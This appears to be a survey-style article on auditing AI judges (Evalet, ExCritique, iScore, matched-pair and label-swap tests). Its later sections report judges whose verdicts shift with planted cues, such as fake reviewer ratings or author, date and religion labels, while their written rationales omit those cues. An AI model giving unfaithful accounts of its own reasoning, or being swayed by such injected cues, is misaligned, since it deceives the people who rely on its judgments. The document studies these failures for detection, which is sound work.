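A reason such as "is more engaging" still applies to a whole answer. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that rates separate passages. One example is an explanation of T cells, a type of immune cell, for a young child. An ordinary judge might give it a middling score for age appropriateness without showing which part lowered the score. Evalet picks out a phrase about cells shooting "special microscopic guns". It labels the phrase as war-related imagery under age appropriateness and as personification under engagement.

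A single prompt tells the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to work through six steps for each criterion:

1. Read the whole text and write down observations.
2. Extract every passage that could matter for the criterion.
3. Explain how each passage matters.
4. Write a short label for what the passage does.
5. Rate that function as positive or negative.
6. Summarize the ratings in an overall explanation.

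Without the first step, the model often overlooked parts of the text. The labels are meant to leave out the topic, so that a user can compare passages from unrelated texts. For example, "In conclusion, the trend is clear" and "To sum up, it supports our view" share no important words, but both signal that an essay is ending. Most of the other models the researchers tried wrote labels tied to the topic.

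The score for a text is the share of its ratings that are positive:

score = positive ratings / all ratings

In Evalet, three positive ratings and one negative one give a score of 75%. Because the score is calculated from the ratings, a user can trace every point, whereas an ordinary rationale may have little to do with the score beside it. Each rating is still a model's judgment. Evalet also produces a new score, so users can't use it to find out why a different judge gave an essay 6 out of 10.

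To compare passages across texts, Evalet turns the labels into embeddings and uses an algorithm called UMAP to place them on a two-dimensional map. Similar labels should appear close together. Dots mark positive ratings and crosses mark negative ones. Clustering algorithms collect similar labels into groups and then into broader groups. GPT-4o mini names and describes the groups, merges broad groups that overlap, and moves smaller groups that seem to be in the wrong place.

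An inspector can then look for groups that mix dots and crosses. Kim and colleagues describe a developer who finds such a mixture among the wordplay in a set of advertisements. The judge rated the metaphor in "Illuminate your next chapter" positively but the one in "Calm is just a drop away!" negatively, for lacking novelty. The judge may have been inconsistent, or the second metaphor may indeed lack novelty. The developer decides that the criterion needs clearer instructions about wordplay.

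Groups in which nearly every rating is positive can also be worth inspecting. The researchers applied the method to 210 pieces of written reasoning by the model DeepSeek-R1 and asked the judge how well the model reflected on its own thinking. The judge gave credit when the model asked itself a question and answered it immediately. This pattern may only imitate reflection, and a high average score would not have shown that the judge was rewarding it.

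### Correcting the judge with examples

A user who disagrees with Evalet can add passages to three lists for each criterion: positive examples, which the judge should rate positively; negative examples, which it should rate negatively; and excluded examples, which it should ignore. The developer in the advertising example puts wordplay on the excluded list because she wants a separate criterion for it. Evalet adds the lists to the prompt the next time it runs.

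After that run, the new map shows the examples as squares. Passages near a positive example should now be dots, those near a negative example should be crosses, and no passages should appear near an excluded example. An empty space is weak evidence that the judge excluded such passages, because the judge may have given them a different label, which would put them elsewhere on the map.

Some ratings will also change by chance. Kim and colleagues found that the judge's evaluations varied even with its randomness setting at zero. Running the old prompt again would show how many ratings change without any new examples. Evalet adds the whole extracted passage as an example, so if the user objects to one phrase in a three-sentence passage, the judge may generalize from the wrong part of it. Testing the new prompt on texts that supplied none of the examples would help reveal this.

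### How passage ratings compare with whole-text ratings

Kim and colleagues compared Evalet with an ordinary prompt that had the same model rate the whole text from 1 to 5 and then quote the relevant passages. The first test used 402 machine-written texts in which people had marked errors of language, fact or accessibility. The second used 432 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set that records which answer in each pair people preferred.

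| Measure | Evalet | Whole-text rating |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human-marked sentences found (recall) | 0.902 | 0.843 |
| Share of selected sentences that people had marked (precision) | 0.607 | 0.615 |
| Preferred answer scored higher, all pairs | 0.801 | 0.755 |
| Preferred answer scored higher, ordinary chat | 0.842 | 0.741 |
| Preferred answer scored higher, difficult chat | 0.559 | 0.529 |
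| Preferred answer scored higher, safety | 0.849 | 0.831 |

For every 100 sentences that people had marked, Evalet would find about 90, and it would also select about 58 that people had not marked. The ordinary prompt would find 84 and select about 53 unmarked ones. Evalet misses fewer errors but gives the user slightly more to check. False alarms may be more common in practice, because the researchers tested each text only on criteria for which people had already found errors in it.

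Evalet's lead on RewardBench is about 20 of the 432 pairs, and the scoring rule may explain some of it. The researchers counted a tie as a wrong answer, and a scale with five values produces more ties than a percentage. If the ordinary prompt had tied on 40 pairs, breaking those ties at random would have closed the gap on average. Kim and colleagues mention pairs of poor answers that got the same low score from the ordinary prompt, while Evalet identified the one with more problems. On the difficult chat questions, neither method was much better than chance.

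Evalet's biggest weakness is that it counts every rating equally. Suppose an essay has nine good passages and one invented source on which its whole argument depends. It scores 90%. Another essay with seven good passages and three clumsy phrases scores 70%, although most teachers would prefer the second essay.

Splitting up a text also removes context. One RewardBench prompt asked how to stab a balloon to make it pop, and Evalet rated several harmless sentences in the answer as harmful. Splitting can also miss qualities that no single passage contains, such as structure or level of detail. Kim and colleagues suggest adding importance ratings and labels for the text as a whole. They also suggest a separate map of the passages that the judge never rated, which users can currently find only by reading the full text.

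### The checks behind a score

*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) studies vision-language models, which can interpret images as well as text. One of these models answers a multiple-choice question about an image and then explains its answer. ExCritique gives the explanation three scores from 0 to 1 and shows how it arrived at each one. GPT-5.4 does most of the checking.

Two of the scores come from He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*. For visual fidelity, a model turns the explanation's claims about the image into yes-or-no questions and answers them by looking at the image:

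visual fidelity = questions answered yes / all questions

Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives. The software first masks any mention of the possible answers. An entailment model then estimates the probability that the remaining text supports each answer:

contrastiveness = P(chosen answer) / sum of P over all answers

He and colleagues illustrate this with a photo of a building with a clock. The model answers that it is noon, but the correct answer is afternoon. Its explanation mentions the clock without giving the time on it. The entailment model gives noon a probability of 0.98, afternoon 0.72 and morning 0.01, so contrastiveness is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01), or 0.57.

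Hossain and colleagues added the third score, concept attribution, to catch omissions. GPT-5.4 lists up to seven visible things that matter for the question and checks which of them the explanation mentions:

concept attribution = listed concepts mentioned / all listed concepts

The ExCritique screen shows a histogram for each score. A user can select a range on each one and limit the results to wrong answers. In one example, this leaves 11 cases. One is a question about which of two solutions has the higher concentration of green particles. Solution A has more particles in the same volume, but the model answers that the concentrations are equal. Its explanation still gets 1.00 for contrastiveness, because that score measures support for the model's own answer, right or wrong.

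Opening a case shows the image, the question, the explanation and the results of each check. The user can see the listed concepts and the phrases that match them, every question about the image with its answer, and the probability for each possible answer. A low score may come from a bad explanation or a bad check, and this view helps the user tell which.

These details matter because the scores are only a rough guide to whether the answer is right. He and colleagues multiplied fidelity by contrastiveness and found that, on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge, the product averaged 0.30 higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. On questions that blind and low-vision people had asked about their own photos, the difference was only 0.06, and for GPT-4o the product was slightly higher for incorrect answers.

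### The cow and the sheep

One case shows how all three scores can mislead. The model is asked about the relationship between a cow and a sheep in a photo and answers that it is symbiotic. The correct answer is that the animals compete, and the model's explanation also discusses competition. The scores are 1.000 for concept attribution, 0.333 for visual fidelity and 0.479 for contrastiveness.

The perfect score for concept attribution means only that the explanation mentions both animals in the picture, which doesn't establish how they are related. Some users of ExCritique questioned the choice of concepts for this reason, and one suggested giving more weight to the relevant ones.

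Visual fidelity has the opposite problem. The explanation's claims about grazing and how animals interact depend on general knowledge that a photo can't confirm. The check treats unconfirmed claims like false ones, so even a sound explanation of why the animals compete could get a low score.

The entailment model gives competition, the correct answer, a probability of 0.995 and symbiosis 0.915, because it assesses each answer separately and the explanation contains material for both. Contrastiveness divides the probability for the model's answer, symbiosis, by the sum of the two, which gives 0.915 / (0.995 + 0.915), or 0.479. The explanation supports both answers almost fully, and the correct one slightly more, but the score alone suggests moderate support for the model's answer. Probabilities of 0.0915 and 0.0995 would give the same score, even though the explanation would then barely support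 either answer, so readers need the separate probabilities to distinguish the two cases.

A low score can also be right for the wrong reason. In another case, the model describes a black shirt as white, and all three scores are close to zero. Low scores are correct here because the explanation makes false claims about the image. But the contrastiveness check had masked the color words, leaving the entailment model almost nothing to assess. The same masking could remove the evidence for a correct explanation that relied on the shirt being black.

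### Labels, groups and maps can mislead

All three tools use additional models to organize the judge's output, and those models also make errors. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways grouping can fail. A model may split texts that mean the same thing, which makes a common problem look rare, or merge texts that mean different things, which creates a false pattern. The paper cites audits in which accuracy was about 94% for short factual answers.

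Reasons for a score are much harder to group. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025), models explained what was wrong with 297 machine-written outputs and then grouped the explanations. GPT-4o scored about 0.14 for agreement with human annotators' groups and the best model scored 0.17, where 1 means identical grouping and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In data on pizza orders, for instance, people separated wrong toppings from wrong variables, but the model put both under "Entity Mislabeling".

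Part of the disagreement arises because people can reasonably group the same errors in different ways. Some of it also came from the explanations, since only about two thirds of the explanations GPT-4o wrote matched what a person had found. When Chirkova and colleagues used artificial explanations that reworded a known set of problems, GPT-4o's grouping score rose to 0.73. A tool that does well on artificial explanations may therefore do much worse on the ones a judge actually gives.

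A label can also be wrong even when the group it describes is sound. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) gives an example in which users complained that an app kept crashing, freezing or closing. The model's summary described crashes "on Android", though none of the complaints shown mentioned Android. Models also usually label one group at a time. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) points out that this can produce duplicate labels, or labels so vague that they would fit several groups.

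Maps add another source of error because an embedding can contain hundreds of numbers, and no flat picture can preserve all the distances between such lists. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites a theoretical result that, for almost all data, any map with a small, fixed number of dimensions misrepresents which points are neighbors. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a group that looks distinct on the screen may not be distinct in the original data.

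Both Evalet and ExCritique use UMAP, which separates groups well but often distorts the distances between them. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and found that analysts commonly interpret those distances anyway. If "humor" is next to "exaggeration" on an Evalet map, that alone doesn't show that the judge treats them alike. ExCritique's map arranges cases by what is in the image, so two explanations with the same fault can be far apart.

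### Checking a group by reading its members

The best safeguard is to read the original texts that make up a group. Suppose a teacher finds 120 passages under the label "lacks supporting evidence". She could draw 20 at random, hide the label and the ratings, and write down what each passage does. Then she can uncover the label and count how many passages fit it. A random draw is important because the passages nearest the center of a group usually fit its label best.

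If 15 of the 20 fit, her best estimate is that about 90 of the 120 belong in the group. With such a small sample, the true number could plausibly be from 64 to 107, so she shouldn't draw conclusions from a small difference between this group and another. Even if all 20 fit, up to about 14% of the group could be misplaced.

The software may have put some relevant passages outside the group, where she won't find them by reading its members. To look for them, she can search all the essays for words such as "source" and "evidence", and read a sample from similar groups and from the ungrouped passages. If many of the passages she finds belong under her label, the count of 120 is too low.

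The labels can also be tested as a set. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) describes a method in which a model sorts new texts into groups using only the labels and descriptions. With 64 groups, it chose correctly 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. The labels were clearly informative, but someone relying on them alone would often look in the wrong group. A teacher could try the same exercise with 30 or 40 passages.

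When two passages in a group have different ratings, the user should read each one in its own essay before deciding that the judge was inconsistent. For example, "This proves that the policy failed" needs support if it stands alone, but not if the previous sentence gives the figures.

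## Changing the text or the prompt to see what moves the score

Suppose the teacher's charts show that essays with citations average a point more than essays without them. The judge may be rewarding the citations, or students who cite sources may write better essays. To find out which, the teacher has to add or remove citations and keep everything else in the essays the same. Reading more of the essays won't separate the two explanations, because citations and better writing occur together, and the judge's own explanations may leave out the cue that changed the score.

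### Matched pairs and reruns

The test uses matched pairs, each made up of an original essay and a copy that differs only in the suspected feature. The judge scores both versions several times, and the teacher subtracts:

d = mean score of the altered copy − mean score of the original

Pairing removes the differences between essays, which are often much larger than the effect of a cue. For example, the model might score each version of 40 essays five times, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between essays and 0.5 between runs. If the teacher compared these essays with 40 different ones that had citations, the standard error of the difference would be 0.27 points. With matched pairs, it would be 0.05 points if the citation moved every score by the same amount.

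She can plot each difference as a dot, with a vertical line at zero. To see how much scores vary when the text stays the same, she can have the judge score the originals another five times, subtract the first five scores from the new ones, and plot the results as a second row of dots. If the first row lies to the right of the second, the citations raise scores. If both rows center on zero but the first is much wider, the citations probably raise some scores and lower others.

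Without the second row, she could easily mistake noise for an effect of the edits. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same two answers to each of 500 prompts, with its randomness setting at zero. Rerunning the comparisons unchanged altered the outcome (a win for either answer or a tie) on 21.2% of the prompts. The rate was 43.4% where a separate run had shown no preference and about 5% where it had shown a strong one. The reruns should therefore use the same cases as the edits, because a set with many close comparisons will be noisier.

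Tests of older judges by Ye and colleagues show why the comparison with an unchanged prompt matters. GPT-4 Turbo kept 85.6% of its verdicts when nothing changed and 85.8% when famous model names replaced neutral labels, so there is no sign that the names had any effect. Without the first figure, the names would seem to have changed one verdict in seven. With a note about majority opinion, it kept only 63.8%, a drop much too large for noise to explain. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges that evaluate computer code, also measures both the effect of biased prompts and the reliability of repeated judgments.

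A judge that gave every essay a 7 would pass all these tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore includes edits that should change the verdict, along with paraphrases and formatting changes that should not. The teacher could replace a correct fact with a false one and check that the score falls.

### Coloring a text by its effect on the score

iScore, the tool for inspecting judges of student summaries, makes many such edits automatically. It scores each new version and underlines the edited part in a color that shows how the score changed. Users can choose from four kinds of edit:

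- **Tokens:** hide one token at a time.
- **Sentences:** hide one sentence at a time.
- **Words:** replace one word at a time with each of its synonyms, skipping common words such as "the".
- **Grammar:** correct the spelling of the whole summary.

On the main color scale, red means the score fell after a change and blue means it rose. A red underline in the sentence view therefore marks a sentence that was helping the summary, though readers can easily mistake it for criticism. The other scale uses darker purple for larger changes in either direction, so it shows which parts matter but not whether they help.

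In the synonym view, clicking a word opens the list of replacements, each with its own color. The word takes the color of the largest change, so a single odd synonym can make it look important. The tool also inserts synonyms in their dictionary form, so "increased" could become "grow", and the score might change because of the broken grammar.

The spelling option produces only one new score, so it underlines the whole summary in one color and can't show which correction affected the score. It offers three correction methods, some of which lose punctuation or other parts of the sentence structure.

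Coscia and colleagues describe an engineer who uses the synonym view on two plagiarized summaries. More complex synonyms generally raise the Content score, which the engineer considers acceptable. But words that don't appear in the textbook tend to lower the Wording score, even though that score is supposed to reward language beyond the source. The engineer decides to retrain the models on more complex summaries.

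### The missing first sentence

One of the three engineers who tried iScore found that removing the first sentence of a summary cut some scores by nearly 90%. The percentage is hard to interpret because the scores are measured in standard deviations from the average. A 90% cut lowers a score of 2.0 by 1.8 standard deviations, but a score of 0.4 by only 0.36.

The drop could be reasonable, because a first sentence often states the main idea. That is one of the criteria for the Content score, so an expert might also take off marks if the main idea were missing. But the engineer suspected a fault in the models. They produce a score using a special token at the start of the input, and they may have relied too heavily on the text near that token.

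The team later retrained the models so that every part of the summary could interact with the whole text. The new models reacted less strongly to the missing sentence. Topic sentences were still just as important to a good summary, so the weaker reaction is evidence of a fault in the original models. Some of the original drop may still have been justified, and Coscia and colleagues don't report how large the drop was after retraining.

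An engineer could also move the first sentence to the end instead of removing it. If the score fell almost as far, the judge would be relying more on the sentence's position than on its content. Moving a sentence can also make a summary harder to follow, so the engineer should move other sentences for comparison. Experts could then score some of the shortened summaries. If they take off as much as the judge does, the judge doesn't need to be fixed.

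### Favorable and unfavorable cues

iScore's edits show which parts of one text matter, while a test of a suspected bias makes the same edit to many texts. Xu and colleagues took 4,500 questions, 500 from each of nine test sets, and had a mix of models answer them. They then made 14 altered copies of each answer, with a favorable and an unfavorable version of seven cues. Seven judges scored the originals and the copies from 1 to 10.

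One question is where a man is if he is lying on moss and looking up at trees. The answer in every copy is a forest. One copy adds that 96% of previous reviewers rated the response as high quality, and another gives the figure as 19%. In the copy with a negative tone, the moss is "wretched" and the forest "miserable".

The table shows the average changes for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the original answers a mean score of 5.84.

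| Favorable version | Change | Unfavorable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers liked the answer | −0.46 | Most reviewers disliked it | −1.56 |
| The author belongs to a well-regarded group | −0.19 | The author is, for example, an extremist | −0.94 |
| An invented citation | +0.02 | Tags and a note saying that sources are missing | −0.79 |
| A few extra phrases | +0.16 | Shorter wording | −0.60 |
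| The answer was carefully revised | +0.77 | Nobody has reviewed this raw AI output | −0.57 |
| GPT-4 wrote the answer | +0.01 | GPT-2 wrote it | −0.38 |
| A neutral, scholarly tone | +0.17 | A negative tone | −0.07 |

The unfavorable cues lowered scores by 0.70 points on average, while the favorable ones barely changed them. The note about careful revision was an exception, raising scores by more than its opposite lowered them. The tiny effect of negative tone may be specific to this kind of judging, since Lukassen and colleagues found that tone still changed current models' verdicts in pairwise tests.

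All seven judges reacted more strongly to unfavorable cues than to favorable ones. The average penalty ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, while the average gain was between 0.02 and 0.24. The true imbalance is larger, because the average gains leave out the two favorable cues that lowered scores.

The imbalance remained when Xu and colleagues used a strict prompt to test whether high scores had left little room to rise. The original answers averaged about 8.5 out of 10 with a lenient prompt and about 5.5 with the strict one. The strict prompt also reduced the penalty, which for GPT-4.1 fell from 0.75 to 0.36 points when the judge gave only a score.

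Xu and colleagues conclude that judges start from a default score and lower it for bad signs more readily than they raise it for good ones. That doesn't explain why praise from reviewers lowered scores. Perhaps any note about reviewers lowers the score because it looks out of place in an answer. If the note itself lowered the score by 1.01 points and its message added or subtracted 0.55, the results would be exactly those in the table. A neutral note, such as "Twelve reviewers have read this answer", would test this idea. The notes about revision show no such general penalty, so the explanation can't cover every kind of note.

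It is also debatable whether a judge should ignore these notes. A warning that most reviewers found an answer unhelpful would be useful evidence if it were true. Xu and colleagues had graduate students compare answers with and without four of the notes and tags, and the students rated the quality as almost identical on average. But the students saw both versions together and could tell that the answer was the same, whereas the judge saw only one version. A fairer comparison would give each person a single version to score.

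### Changing the scoring prompt

Changes to the instructions can also shift scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, began with a judge scoring a financial advice assistant, where adding one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt had shifted the scores of unrelated answers. They then tested five judges on a scale from 1 to 5, changing the prompt while keeping the answers fixed.

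The original rubric described the scores in order from 1 to 5. The researchers reversed the order, shuffled it, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. In another test, they added a reference answer worth 5 points. The table shows the percentage of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers that people had also scored.

| Judge | Reversed order | Shuffled order | Letters | Roman numerals | 5-point reference |
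|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
| Mistral Small | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |

Most of the changes were probably small. With the reversed rubric, GPT-4o's scores moved by an average of 0.29 points across all scores, or about 1.2 points among those that changed. The percentages also include some noise. Li and colleagues set the judges' randomness to zero but did not subtract the changes that would have come from rerunning the same prompt.

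Changing a score doesn't necessarily make it worse. Reversing the rubric changed almost half of Qwen3-8B's scores, but their correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522. On a second set of human-scored answers, the correlation fell from 0.504 to 0.489. Li and colleagues advise against shuffling the rubric because it usually made scores less accurate, but shuffling raised GPT-4o's correlation on BiGGen Bench from 0.567 to 0.595. The best order has to be tested for each judge and task.

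The reference answer had the largest effect for every judge except Qwen3-8B, partly because it adds information. A 5-point reference gave some of the highest correlations with human scores. References worth 1 to 4 points were riskier because DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to score other answers close to the reference. An inspector can check for this pull by drawing a histogram of the judge's scores for each reference score and seeing whether the peak moves with the reference score.

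*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats typos, line breaks and synonyms in a prompt as tests of the same judge, but says a reordered rubric in effect creates a new measuring instrument. On this view, a new rubric order needs its own reliability test, and scores from the two versions don't belong in the same histogram.

Yorke also changed the instructions and, like Lukassen and colleagues, subtracted the changes that occur when the same prompt is rerun. When the prompt put accuracy first, 26.9% of the outcomes changed. Rerunning the old prompt changed 21.2% of outcomes and rerunning the new one changed 19.3%, so the new instructions changed about 6.7 percentage points more than the average of the two reruns. The overall score moved by only 0.49 points out of 100, because changes in favor of each model mostly canceled out.

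Another prompt asked for a verdict without reasoning. The excess was 28.2 points, mostly because ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes. But this prompt also dropped the instructions to check for errors and to write a reference answer first, so the missing reasoning may not be the cause. Removing one instruction at a time would show which mattered.

Matched prompts can also reveal bias in what a model writes. *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents TreeTracer, a tool for inspecting text generation rather than scoring. TreeTracer puts different groups of words, such as male and female names, into the same prompt and combines hundreds of continuations in a branching diagram. It also compares each word's probability in the two contexts, even if the word appeared in only one of them.

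### Edits that change too much

All these tests assume that an edit changes only one thing. Hiding a sentence can leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to, and the score may change because of that instead of the missing content. One of the iScore engineers found that removing punctuation drastically lowered both scores. Human graders might also give lower marks to a summary without punctuation, so this doesn't prove that the judge gives punctuation too much weight.

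Even small damage to a text can push judgments in one direction. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four judges decide whether each of 3,822 answers pointed to one person, the other or neither. The answers were to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two workers lacked stamina. Adding typos to about 30% of the words changed 10.7% of the decisions by Llama-3.1-8B, 1.7% of those by GPT-5.4 and 1.2% of those by Gemma 4 12B.

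Across the kinds of damage, the judges were much more likely to switch from "neither" to one of the two people than the reverse, by as much as 120 to 1. Random errors in the text therefore shifted the verdicts mostly in one direction. To allow for this, an inspector who hides a suspicious phrase should also hide other phrases of the same length in the same text. If the score falls by a similar amount each time, the suspicious phrase probably has no special effect on it.

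Rewrites look more natural but can change the quality of a text. Xu and colleagues had six graduate students compare 500 answers with versions rewritten for length or tone, on a scale where 3 meant equal quality. The average ratings were 2.94 for length and 2.97 for tone, so the typical rewrite was about as good as the original. But the students judged the rewrite worse in 6.3% of individual ratings for length and 5.2% for tone. An inspector can remove the pairs that people rated unequal and check whether the effect remains.

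### Parts that work together

Editing one part at a time can miss parts that work together. Suppose an essay states its thesis in both the first and the last sentence, and the judge gives it a 6 if either sentence is present and a 2 if both are missing. Hiding either sentence alone doesn't change the score, so the tool colors neither, even though removing both lowers the score by four points.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve this problem by adding the parts in every possible order:

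Shapley value of a part = average rise in the score when that part is added, over all orders

In the example, whichever sentence comes first raises the score from 2 to 6, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of 2 points. The two values add up to the 4 points that the sentences contribute together.

Coscia and colleagues suggest Shapley values as a more accurate option for iScore that requires more computation. Hiding one sentence at a time in a ten-sentence essay takes ten new scores. An exact Shapley calculation needs a score for every combination of sentences, which is 1,024 for ten sentences and over a million for 20. In practice, software estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Many of those combinations are disconnected fragments, so the problem of unnatural text gets worse.

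Even simple edits can require thousands of judgments. If an essay has 150 words to replace and four synonyms for each, changing one word at a time produces 600 versions. Scoring each version five times takes 3,000 judgments.

Gradient attribution usually takes much less compute than scoring edited texts. It works backward through the model to estimate how much the score would change if the numbers representing each token changed slightly. The simplest form covers every token in one backward pass, without editing the text. But changing a token's numbers slightly is not the same as removing a sentence, so the two methods can give different results for which parts of the text matter.

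Gradients also require access to the model's weights, so they can't be used with closed commercial judges. For these judges, an inspector can save money by hiding whole sentences first, then testing single words only in the sentences that changed the score when hidden.

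## Comparing written explanations with what changed the verdict

Suppose the teacher has run her matched pairs and found that adding a citation raises an essay's score. She can then check whether the judge's rationales mention citations. If they mention only the argument and the style, they leave out something that raised the score, and someone who read them without running the test would have missed it.

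### Plausible, consistent or faithful

A rationale is plausible if an informed reader would accept it as a reason for the score. It agrees with the score if the strengths and faults it lists fit the number. It is faithful if it names what produced the score. A judge might give an essay an 8 because of an invented citation but write that the argument is clear and well organized. If that description is accurate, the rationale is plausible and fits an 8, but it isn't faithful.

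Researchers can measure plausibility by comparing a model's reasons with those of human graders. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) did this for writing assessments, using the same kind of similarity score that LLM Comparator uses to group reasons. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored accurately and gave reasons close in meaning to the human ones. But a model trained on a lot of essay feedback can write what a human grader would probably write, regardless of what led to its own score.

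Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had a second model decide whether a judge's critique supported its verdict. The judges checked answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria. In seven of eight setups, critique and verdict agreed more often when the judge gave the verdict first. But a language model writes its output in order, so a critique written after the verdict can't have influenced it. The higher agreement may only mean that the judge wrote the critique to suit the verdict.

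### Contradictions that a reader can see

The teacher can catch some disagreements, such as warm praise next to a 3, in a table that lists each rationale beside its score. With thousands of essays, the teacher could have a second model guess each score from its rationale, then plot the guesses against the real scores. The dots farthest from the diagonal are the cases to read first.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares how language-model judges and experts score students' math solutions. In two of its cases, the judge named the student's key error but still gave too many points. The judges tended to be lenient when a solution took a plausible path or reached the right answer.

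An inspector can also look for one reason that supports opposite verdicts. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) shows two loan applications with identical finances that differ in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one rationale and as a concern outweighed by good credit in the other. Neither rationale gave religion as a reason.

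Debt can't explain why the decisions differed, because it was the same in both applications. Religion may not explain it either, since rerunning one application unchanged might also have produced a different decision. Ordinary data rarely contains two nearly identical cases, so an inspector usually has to create them.

### Swapping the labels on two answers

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, created such cases and counted how often the rationales mentioned what had changed. They took 100 pairs of answers each from ELI5, in which people explain factual matters in simple language, and LitBench, a collection of creative writing. Six judges chose the better answer in each pair and gave a brief reason.

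The prompt ended with an invented statement about each answer, for example that someone wrote it in 1950 or in 2025. Other labels gave the source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown), the author's age, gender or ethnicity, or whether the author was educated. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time and the answers in the same order. The study defines two rates:

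verdict shift rate = pairs whose winner changes when the labels swap / all pairs

cue acknowledgment rate = rationales that mention the label / all rationales

When factual answers carried date labels, GPT-4o had a verdict shift rate of 30% and an acknowledgment rate of 0%. Qwen3-235B had a similar shift rate, 32%, but mentioned the date in 57% of its rationales. Mentioning the label evidently didn't stop the label from affecting the verdict.

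The table gives the results for creative writing, in percent.

| Judge | Shift from date labels | Date mentioned | Shift from education labels | Education mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |

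Claude 3 Haiku's choice of the better story depended heavily on which one had the 2025 label, but none of its rationales mentioned a date. Across all the labels, the average shift was about 23% for creative writing and 18% for factual answers, while the rate of mentions was 2% for creative writing and 10% for factual answers. Perhaps a recent date is easier to give as a reason for preferring a factual answer than a story, because newer information may be more accurate.

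Source labels produced smaller shifts for most judges, usually in favor of human authors, and almost never appeared in the rationales. Gender labels had little overall effect and appeared in no rationales. On factual answers, ethnicity labels appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's rationales and 25% of Gemma 3 27B's, but the shifts were only 3% and 0%. A label can therefore appear in rationales without making an overall difference to the verdicts.

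### Two ways of counting a shift

The definition of the verdict shift rate doesn't match the numbers in the results. The text of the study defines it as the share of verdicts that change. The notes to its tables describe a difference between two selection rates:

net shift = share choosing answer 1 when it has the 2025 label − share choosing answer 1 when answer 2 has it

An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), found no mention of a label in any rationale from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also gives the selection rates behind GPT-4o's 30%, which are 72% and 42%. With those rates, anywhere from 30 to 86 verdicts in 100 could have changed. At the low end, all 30 followed the 2025 label, while at the high end, 58 followed it and 28 went against it.

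The difference is arguably the better measure of a bias in one direction, because random changes go both ways and largely cancel out. But opposite biases can cancel out too, so the gender results, with net shifts between −6 and +4, don't rule out a judge that favors men on some topics and women on others. Small differences are also uncertain with only 100 pairs. GPT-4o's 30-point difference is much larger than chance would be likely to produce, but a 6-point preference for human authors may be due to chance.

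The acknowledgment rate has a different weakness: it covers all the rationales, including those for verdicts that didn't change. This doesn't matter when the rate is zero. But Qwen3-235B wrote 200 rationales for the factual pairs, and 114 of them (57%) mentioned the date. If the verdict changed for 32 pairs, those pairs account for 64 rationales, and all or none of the 64 could have mentioned the date. The 57% therefore doesn't show whether Qwen mentioned the date when its verdict changed.

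The prompt may also have discouraged mentions of the labels. For the factual questions, its instructions were to consider correctness and clarity, and to explain briefly why the chosen response was better. A judge following those instructions would write about the text. If the instructions had been to list everything that influenced the choice, the judges might have mentioned the labels more often.

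### Newer models and longer reasoning

All six judges are now old, and some of these reactions may have faded. For instance, Lukassen and colleagues found that famous model names no longer clearly affect current judges. Arcuschin and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on the related task of deciding whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students.

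Their software doesn't need a list of suspected biases. A language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes features that might matter. The software writes two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the feature and one that removes or weakens it, and compares the decisions. It looks at the pairs whose two versions received different decisions, and reports a hidden bias if those decisions favor one version more often than chance would explain and the rationales cite the feature in no more than 30% of those pairs.

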